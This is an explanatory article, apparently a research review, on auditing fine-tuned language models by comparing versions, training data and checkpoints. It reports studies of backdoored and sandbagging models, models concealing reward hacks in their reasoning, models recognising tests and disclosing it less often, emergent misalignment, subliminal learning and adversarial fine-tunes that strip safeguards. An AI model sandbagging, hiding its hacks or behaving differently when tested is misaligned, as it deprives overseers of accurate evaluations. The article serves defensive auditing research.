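Most of these tests are easier than a real audit. In the backdoor study, the poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* acknowledges that in a real attack they might be a tiny fraction of a large, legitimate fine-tune, whose own changes would fill the top directions. ADL has the same difficulty. When Minder and colleagues applied it to broad chat training, the kind that turns a raw model into a product, it found little or no trace. They suggest that narrow organisms are poor stand-ins for such training, which, if true, makes nearly every number in this field somewhat less impressive.

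The methods do find changes in ordinary fine-tunes, including the emoji and the Midjourney prompts. *Diff Mining* also examined a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and found that the tokens fine-tuning boosted most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which is consistent with a model that has learned to think aloud. But anyone would notice these changes after chatting with the models for a minute or two.

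A more promising use is to compare checkpoints during training. Goodfire studied a small OLMo model undergoing reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Before this training, the model refused a certain mildly harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts, and by the end it complied once in 100. After 5% of the training, ordinary sampling still gave 50,000 refusals, but amplifying the difference between the starting model and this early checkpoint, with $\alpha = 20$, produced compliance in 1 of 25 answers. Amplification therefore gave a correct early warning in this case, though the result covers only one request and one training run.

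At least one audit of a commercial model has also used amplification. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on it, which *Diff Mining* cites alongside Goodfire's post as a source for the method. Developers have good reason to start with amplification, because it needs only the logits of two checkpoints, which they already have, and it produces sample answers that a reviewer can read without training in interpretability. *Diff Mining* describes crosscoders, by contrast, as computationally prohibitive, and Anthropic had not yet applied its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to a frontier model when it presented the method in March 2026.

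## Does comparing two versions reveal more than testing one?

Having two versions of a model gives an auditor an advantage even without looking inside either one. When both versions answer the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set tends to raise or lower both scores together, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how large this advantage is in tests of language models.

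### The same questions for both versions

Suppose that models A and B each answer $n$ questions. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of their scores on single questions, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' scores on the same question. The difference between their average scores has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A \sigma_B}{n}.$$

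The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the error to expect from chance. If the models answer separate sets of questions, $\rho$ is zero and the helpful last term disappears.

Suppose both models get 90% of 1,000 questions right. The score on each question, marked right or wrong, has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. With separate question sets, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.18/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. With the same questions and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' scores, it is $\sqrt{0.036/1000}$, or 0.6 points. A real fall of two points would be fairly obvious with shared questions but hard to distinguish from chance with separate sets. To get the same precision with separate sets, the auditor would need 5,000 questions for each model.

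At a correlation of 0.8, the two models get different results on only about 36 of the 1,000 questions. The rest contribute nothing to the difference between their scores, so chance in those results doesn't affect the comparison.

The correlation is higher when the models do badly on the same questions. Miller's worked examples, which use invented models, have correlations between 0.37 and 0.64. A model and its own fine-tune should correlate more strongly than that, but each version's words are chosen partly at random, independently of the other's, which limits the correlation. Asking each question several times and averaging the results raises that limit. Miller also warns about questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, so an auditor who ignored them could easily mistake noise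 for a change. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to more than two models, which would suit a developer with a series of checkpoints, though it assumes that questions are equally related within every group.

This precision applies only to the difference between the two versions' scores. The new model's own score still has a standard error of almost one point. The calculation also helps only with questions that somebody thought to ask.

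### An auditor that writes its own questions

In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a "diffing agent", a language model that chooses questions to ask two other models and looks for systematic differences between them. The agent saw the models' answers but not their reasoning. It had up to ten turns and could request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team instructed it to assume that the models were identical until it could reject this at the 5% level, to look for prompts that contradicted its own theory, and to report that it found no difference if the theory failed. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, each time with a different "seed", a short prompt to start from, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday morning.

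Nearly every run on pairs of released Gemini models produced a finding, and the findings that the researchers spot-checked held up. Many were trivial, such as Gemini 3 Flash often naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. Others were about safety. When asked for help with weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently added a suicide helpline to its refusal, while Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor always refused.

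An agent told to look for differences might invent some, so the team also gave it two identical models. It rarely reported a difference, and the researchers expect that having a second agent check its conclusions would reduce false positives further.

To find out what the agent misses, they planted behaviours in a model, combining seven triggers, such as a prompt under 30 words or a prompt that mentions an animal, with three behaviours: replying in French, never using the letter "e", and writing British English. The model received the instruction to perform the behaviour only if another language model had confirmed that the trigger was present, so that it would otherwise behave normally. The agent earned half a point for finding the trigger, half a point for finding the behaviour, and a quarter point for a description that was correct but too narrow.

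The agent often solved the puzzle at least partly. In one run, it reported that the altered model answered in French when an English prompt was shorter than about 175 characters, which is close to the planted 30-word rule. But it was generally better at finding what had changed than when the change occurred. For example, it did badly in a run where spelling mistakes triggered British English and none of the 50 seeds contained a spelling mistake. The researchers warn that this pattern may depend on the triggers and behaviours they chose. If it holds more widely, people looking for a backdoor's trigger may struggle to find it this way.

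The most direct evidence comes from comparing the agent with a nearly identical one that could question only the altered model. The team had to invent subtler behaviours for this test, because the single-model agent often noticed the original ones without help. In the new behaviours, the model gave answers about 10% longer than usual, or did the opposite of what it normally did when writing mathematics or indenting Python code. The agent with access to both models did better on these for almost every combination of trigger and behaviour. For example, when a mention of an animal triggered the change in indentation, it reported that one model indented by four spaces and the other by two, though it did not identify animals as the trigger. The single-model agent instead reported that the model called all its dogs and cats Barnaby.

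This result is convincing, but it applies mainly to changes that look normal in isolation. The single-model agent had very little chance of noticing that answers were 10% longer than usual, because it didn't know the usual length. Comparing versions helped much less with obvious changes, such as a model suddenly answering in French. The flattery in the GPT-4o update may have been closer to the subtle kind, since a slightly too agreeable answer doesn't look like a malfunction.

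### Harmless differences in the way

Google DeepMind's diffing agent failed to detect the gender assumption in a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. The model's advice on what to wear to a wedding, for example, reflects that assumption. The agent compared the model with the original Gemma and found many differences that seemed to be real, but none was about gender. The fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, left out explanations of its code, and no longer mentioned that it was an AI when it discussed medical matters.

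The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had slightly damaged the model, and that the damage was more noticeable than the behaviour they were looking for. They call this a failure of the model organism and not of the agent, which is a fair judgement of the experiment. But ordinary fine-tunes also change many things at once, and an auditor who has to approve one can't ask for a version with fewer changes.

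Kempf and colleagues tested the same kind of model and also missed the assumption, perhaps for a different reason. They gave both versions 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and later found that few of the prompts gave the fine-tune any occasion to express the assumption and that it never did. A fixed set of prompts can't reveal a habit that none of the prompts elicit. Google DeepMind's agent could have asked about weddings, but presumably it found something else to report first.

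Kempf and colleagues mainly set out to compare two ways of describing differences. In the simpler one, a language model lists how each pair of answers differs, and the program then groups similar remarks and summarises each group in a sentence. The other method passes the answers through a third model and counts which of that model's internal features are active more often for one version than for the other. On 500 fresh prompts, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate and interesting, but the simpler method's were usually more readable. For example, where the simpler method described a model as using tables to present information, the feature-based method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters.

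Their most practical example compares the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented, and the researchers confirmed them by counting. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The extra tables are harmless, but the case shows that these methods can catch unannounced changes in a released product.

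A less comfortable example is a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The plain method correctly detected that the fine-tuned model gave dangerous advice. This description identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test answers. The average answer had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a difference that shows up in nearly every answer. An auditor who sorts the findings by how common they are will therefore see the dangerous one well down the list. Kempf and colleagues don't consider these methods well enough tested to serve as a safety audit on their own.

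Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard more strictly against false findings. One language model compares sample answers from both versions and proposes a difference. A second model then scores how well answers the first did not see fit that description, without being told which version wrote them. The researchers keep the proposal only if those scores separate the two versions better than chance would. Because they test dozens of proposals at once, they also apply a correction that aims to keep false ones below 5% of those accepted.

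They tried it on a Llama model after editing ten facts directly in its weights. A standard set of yes-or-no questions about personality and values showed almost no change, but in its written answers the edited model kept bringing up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union (one of the edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital) and was more willing to justify harm or deception. On average, 41 of 135 proposals survived with the personality prompts. Both tests compared the same two models, so the improvement came from reading whole answers instead of counting "yes" and "no".

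The choice of prompts mattered just as much. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 proposals survived with the personality prompts, so an auditor who used only those would have found nothing wrong. About ten of 50 survived with prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects, because the model left blanks or got facts wrong more often than it had before that training.

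### The record of auditors with one model

The model with 52 beliefs about reward models, in which *Diff Mining* later found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", came from an auditing contest that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held in 2025. Four teams had to discover the model's hidden objective, and three succeeded. This is the best-known success for auditing a complete model, but according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

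A later contest went worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two "sandbagged" (performed below their real ability) on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. In a second phase of 80 hours, the team could also train the models, and it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

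In the second phase, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so it is more useful for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

The blue team had a weaker model for reference, known to be honest, but not the original that the tested models came from. Comparing their scores with the original's would probably have separated the honest models from the sandbaggers, because the rules required every honest model to score within five points of the model it came from, and every sandbagger to gain at least ten points on some test when it received the password. Real auditors can't count on such rules, and an honest model that has become worse at something would look like a sandbagger.

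Contests like these involve few models and can't be repeated once the teams know the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an agent that audits each of the collection's 56 model organisms 16 times. The agent succeeds if any of its ten final guesses matches the hidden behaviour, which is a rather generous criterion. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The average success rate across all tools was only 22.2% on the organisms that were hardest to audit.

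These rates would probably be higher with a stronger agent, since the one in the study ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Some of the organisms may also be at fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller, Qwen-based versions and required each to show its behaviour in over half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed. No auditor can be blamed for missing a behaviour that barely exists. (The main AuditBench results come from larger, Llama-based versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.)

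Comparing these numbers with those of the diffing agents would be unfair, because the models and the scoring were different. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It gave the same automated auditors first a suspect model and then a model built from the difference between the suspect and the original. The suspects had a hidden liking for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, which they revealed only when the subject came up.

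The researchers build the second model by training a small add-on for the original that makes it imitate the suspect's answers to 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on works like hidden text placed before each prompt. It is too small to copy every difference between the suspect and the original, so it mostly learns the strongest and most consistent ones. As a result, the second model mentions Fanta where the suspect would not.

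| Share of 30 sessions in which the auditor found the preference | Suspect model only | Model built from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Owls, auditor Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls, AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta, auditor Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta, AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |

Having the original model was not enough by itself. When Talaei and colleagues used a LoRA adapter or retrained the whole model instead of the small add-on, Petri's success rate fell to 10% and 17% for owls and rose only to 47% for Fanta. They think larger copies also reproduce the many small changes that conceal the preference. They accept that the add-on's success also depends partly on how they created the preferences. They trained each suspect to imitate a copy of itself that had an extra instruction in front of its prompts, and the add-on has much the same form as that instruction. They got similar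 amplification with another model family and after further training, but an auditor shouldn't expect a 100% success rate with a preference that arose in some other way.

### When the difference is zero, or has the wrong sign

The agent that audited a single model noticed the model's habit of naming cats Barnaby. It got no points for this because nobody had planted the habit, though the agent may well have been right. The unaltered model probably had the same habit, in which case comparing the two models would not reveal it. This habit is harmless, but a comparison would also miss a sleeper agent's policy inherited from the unaltered model.

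The problem is worse with sandbagging. Comparison with the original would work in the contest because the original was honest and its abilities were known. But if a model acquired a dangerous skill during training and learned to hide it at the same time, its scores would match its predecessor's. A change audit based on those scores would show no change, with a small standard error.

A comparison can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account of the safety work on Google's latest Gemini model, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacks" to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that earn a good score without properly doing the task. Words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, according to Google's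 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). An auditor who compared the first and last checkpoints by counting those words would have reported a great improvement.

In fact, signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often. This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures.

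Something similar happens with test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor could therefore find the newer model more or less aware of tests, depending on whether they measure how often it recognises a test or how often it volunteers that it has.

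A model can look safer because it has become better at recognising tests, even if it treats its users no differently. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 72% of tests, the auditor measures a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls by more than a quarter, to 2.0%. Asking both versions more questions would only make the auditor more confident that the model had improved. A whole-system audit that relied on the same tests would also underestimate misbehaviour, but it would not report a false improvement.

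## Can a fine-tune be judged from its training data?

The training data for a fine-tune is often a file of a few thousand prompts and answers in ordinary language. An auditor, or a language model working for one, can read all of it, which isn't possible with the change in the weights. But two findings that researchers reported in 2025 make it doubtful that the file reliably predicts how the new model will behave, as it would have to for auditing a fine-tune to be much like reviewing a code diff. In one, the effects of the training spread far beyond its subject. In the other, a model picked up a preference from data with no visible connection to it.

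### Narrow training, broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security hole, given without comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, for example, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4.1 with the same fine-tuning was about 50%.

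The rate depends a lot on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The control experiments pose the greatest difficulty for judging a fine-tune by reading its data. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when only the requests were changed, so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. A filter that looks for vulnerable code would treat the two insecure-code datasets alike, but Betley and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the intent that the answers imply.

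Models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice also gave misaligned answers, up to 40% of the time. Six of the model organisms in the ADL tests were fine-tuned this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared obviously wrong advice with subtly wrong advice in several fields. The subtly wrong advice, which a reader is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment.

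This study also offers the leading explanation. The researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on texts that quote morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. Strengthening a villain character helps the model fit a dataset of bad advice about cars, because a villain would give such advice, but it also strengthens the villain's other habits.

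In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, which is good evidence that such features can cause the behaviour. It is less clear whether they fully explain it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) consider the question open, because the supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data.

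When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, they saw misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75% bad examples. The toxic persona feature was already rising at 5%, when the misalignment tests still gave a score of zero. An auditor could therefore have seen a change inside the model before the tests found any misalignment. A developer could make each dataset look even cleaner by spreading the bad examples over several fine-tunes. The damage was easy to repair in this case. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of an insecure-code model to 0.1%.

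The same data also affects models differently. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour differed in which of eight kinds they showed, such as deception or discrimination.

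Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early helps avoid misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it does. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill and no detectable misalignment. Betley and colleagues studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and concluded that early stopping is not a simple remedy, because the model's skill was still improving after misalignment had appeared. All the checkpoints in a run share the same training data, so an auditor has to test them to find out which is safe.

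### A preference for cats in a list of numbers

An auditor can at least see that insecure code is insecure, but the training data in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, has no such visible flaw. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt that tells it to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

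The effect can be strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give the best explanation so far. They argue that the instruction to love cats mostly acts by adding one direction to the teacher's activations,

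$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average of } \big( h(\text{cat prompt} + x) - h(\text{neutral prompt} + x) \big),$$

where $h$ is the model's activation and $x$ runs over the number prompts. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. The student can predict those numbers better if it learns the same shift, and in the student, too, the shift produces a liking for cats.

The students hardly learned the preference when the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing numbers, but they did learn it when the researchers used the direction without any system prompt. The account also predicts which animal preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the strength of the direction's effect on the original Qwen model correlated at 0.75 with the student's final preference. The account also explains why teacher and student usually need the same base model, since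 a given direction affects numbers differently in different models. So an auditor may learn more from finding out which model wrote the data than from reading it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, thought the danger was limited because the effect disappeared in their tests when they trained all the weights, and was weak for adapters of very low or very high rank. Feng and colleagues have since shown that part of this result came from the choice of learning rate. When the rate is tuned separately for each rank, transfer is strongest at rank 1 and falls steadily as the rank rises. Full fine-tuning gave only 3% with the 25,800 lists, but it can transfer a preference with far more data. Feng and colleagues also found that penalties meant to keep a fine-tune close to the original model made the transfer stronger, whereas a cautious developer would expect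 them to weaken it.

Nief and colleagues also found that a trained preference can depend on the system prompt, which matters more for testing. They used Qwen's default system prompt when training a student to like wolves. The student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 13% with an empty one, not far above the original model's 9%. An auditor who tests with a different system prompt from the one in the training data could miss the preference almost completely.

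Finding the responsible examples is difficult even when the auditor has the trained student. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The best one worked well for a Qwen model that had learned to like dogs, where training on the top-ranked 30% of examples had the same effect as training on all of them. It worked less well for elephants, and ranking whole examples was nearly useless for an OLMo model. Selecting the tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have diverged, about 10% of the data, was more reliable, but this requires the other teachers, which an auditor rarely has. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that existing ways to prevent subliminal learning work only if one already knows the trait.

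Some hidden influences are easier to detect. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a language model removes every answer that hints at the preference. Later researchers found that people and language models could often still detect traces in the remaining text. The trait may also be easier to detect in the weights than in the data here. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the trait from the student's LoRA adapter, without the training data.

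### Side effects of harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Later measurements suggest that the effect is real but usually modest. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on ordinary instructions that didn't mention safety, and the model's rate of unsafe answers to hostile prompts rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. Ordinary instructions that touched on safety raised it to only 41.85%. Secure code raised it to 47.85%, slightly more than insecure code did (45.40%). Someone ranking these datasets by how dangerous they looked would therefore have got the order wrong. However, these are differences of a few points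 on one model, and they might not appear if the training were repeated.

For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models barely changed on any of the eight kinds of misbehaviour. Their training was lighter, with one pass through the data and a LoRA adapter, whereas the Qwen3-14B experiment used three passes and trained all the weights. It is therefore reasonable to expect a harmless fine-tune to weaken refusals slightly or not at all, and the data alone isn't enough to tell which.

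### An auditor with the data and both models

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face this problem constantly, because a customer may be trying to remove the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent from Claude Sonnet 4 that inspects a fine-tune before release and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, all made from OpenAI models. The harmful ones came from published attacks in which each training example looks harmless and the resulting models mostly misbehave only when a request takes a particular form. The training data for the benign ones included general instructions, questions about proteins and texts in Kashmiri.

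The researchers gave the agent up to six tools. It could read single training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset from other models, query the original and fine-tuned models, and run Python code. It could also run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, or an adapted version in which it rewrote the requests to suit the fine-tune, for example by adding a system prompt from the training data. The researchers ran 20 audits of each fine-tune with each set of tools, over 1,400 in all. The table shows the share of harmful fine-tunes detected at three false positive rates.

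| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
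| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that could only question the two versions of the model caught 1.4% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate, which is barely better than chance. Google DeepMind's diffing agent did much better with the same kind of access, but its task was to find any difference, and many differences appeared in answers to ordinary prompts. Here the agent had to guess what form of request would bring out the harm. The training data contains that form, so an agent that has read the data knows how to test the model. This is probably also why the adapted benchmark did better than the standard one when the agent had the data in both cases. In this setting, knowing what changed is most useful for deciding how to test the resulting model.

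More tools did not always help. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent did slightly worse with the data and questions than with the data alone. Adding the summary to the adapted benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding Python then raised it to 56.2%. These jumps are weak evidence about the tools' value. With 20 audits of each of five benign fine-tunes, a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so one or two benign audits with unusually high scores can greatly lower the detection rate. At a 5% false positive rate, detection was between 57% and 61% with each of the same three sets of tools.

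Some of the false alarms were justified, because an agent with more tools could find real weaknesses in the benign fine-tunes. The Kashmiri model, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were of little use. "Benign" describes what the customer wanted, so an auditor deciding whether the new model is acceptable may still be right to object. Egler and colleagues also acknowledge that a skilled auditor can prompt an ordinary model into misbehaving, which would make almost any fine-tune look dangerous.

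The agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It was worst at detecting subliminal learning, where the dataset consisted of numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model. When it caught this fine-tune, it had often mistaken the instruction to reply with "just the numbers" for a trick to get around the safeguards, and found harmful answers while testing that theory.

Running several audits helped a good deal. The researchers gave a second agent the reports of ten separate audits, each with only the data and questions, and let it investigate further. It detected 49.4% of the harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4 would presumably improve on these figures, but in this test even the best set of tools missed over 40% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate, and an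 attacker who is caught can try again.

### Forecasts before training

All of these audits happen after training. Predicting the result from the data would take less compute and be somewhat safer, because the developer would never create the bad model. One approach uses *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as flattery. A developer can measure how far each training example points in that direction, then rank the examples by the risk that they will teach the trait. Weckbecker and colleagues note that this takes little compute but doesn't model how an example changes the weights.

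The method in *From Data to Behavior* is related, but requires no direction prepared in advance. It runs the original model on the $n$ training examples, averages the activations $h_i$ at the last token of each, and adds the average to the model's activations $a$ while it answers test questions:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

If the model now names pandas more often, the forecast is that fine-tuning will have the same effect. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this on four datasets with hidden preferences, in which neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could find anything suspicious. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

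| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The one for Reagan has the right direction but is far off in scale, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could be worth running as a first check. However, the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, and an auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't tell which result is best. The auditor also has to think of the right topics to ask about, such as pandas.

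*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured forecasting on a much larger scale. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question asks whether training on a certain dataset would make a certain model clearly worse in one respect, such as deception or flattery. Leading language models did about as well as chance when simply asked to read 100 examples and make a forecast. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

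The researchers did better by splitting the task. An agent investigates the dataset, and a reader then scores how coherently the data pushes towards the failure in question and how strongly it pushes towards any failure. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how common that failure is in general and the target model's existing tendency towards it. This method was right 69.7% of the time when fitted on weaker models and tested on stronger ones with unfamiliar datasets, which is roughly the position of a developer with a new model.

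That accuracy is well above chance but too low for approving a fine-tune. In the benchmark, about 22% of cases go wrong. If the forecaster is equally reliable on good and bad cases, then out of 100 cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 bad ones, miss seven, and raise 24 false alarms. The benchmark is also easier than practice in some ways, because each dataset has only 1,000 examples and the forecaster is told which failure to look for.

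Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster's scores to remove conversations from a set of 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. On multiple-choice tests, all four models trained on the remaining conversations showed less misalignment than models trained on all 1,000. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, GPT-4.1, the only model they tested this way, showed no clear benefit. Removing the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked just as well, even on the multiple-choice tests.

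## Is a code change easier to check than a whole codebase?

People have audited both changes and whole systems for much longer in software than in AI models. A reviewer can read a code diff, and a tester can run the old and new programs on the same input to see whether only the new one crashes. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so how well these checks work also affects how far people can trust AI systems.

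### Two tasks in one contest

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' AI systems had to find and fix security flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the results. (Several of them had competed in it.)

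The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them handmade imitations of past ones, so that language models could not have memorised them in training. One of the programs was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) describes how the organisers inserted flaws into curl's existing source code. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours.

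In a diff task, which simulated developers merging a change, a system received the old code and a diff, and had to find flaws that the diff introduced or exposed. In a full scan, which simulated the release of a new version, it received only the code, and the flaws could be anywhere. To prove a flaw in either task, the system had to produce an input that made the program crash or otherwise fail.

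The diffs with planted flaws had between 163 and 1,407 changed lines, while the programs had between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines. Even the longest of these diffs was less than a tenth the size of the smallest program. The winning team still planned to use as much computing on each diff task as on each full scan. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team set aside about 3,000 processor cores for each six-hour diff task and 1,500 for each 12-hour full scan, or about 18,000 core-hours either way.

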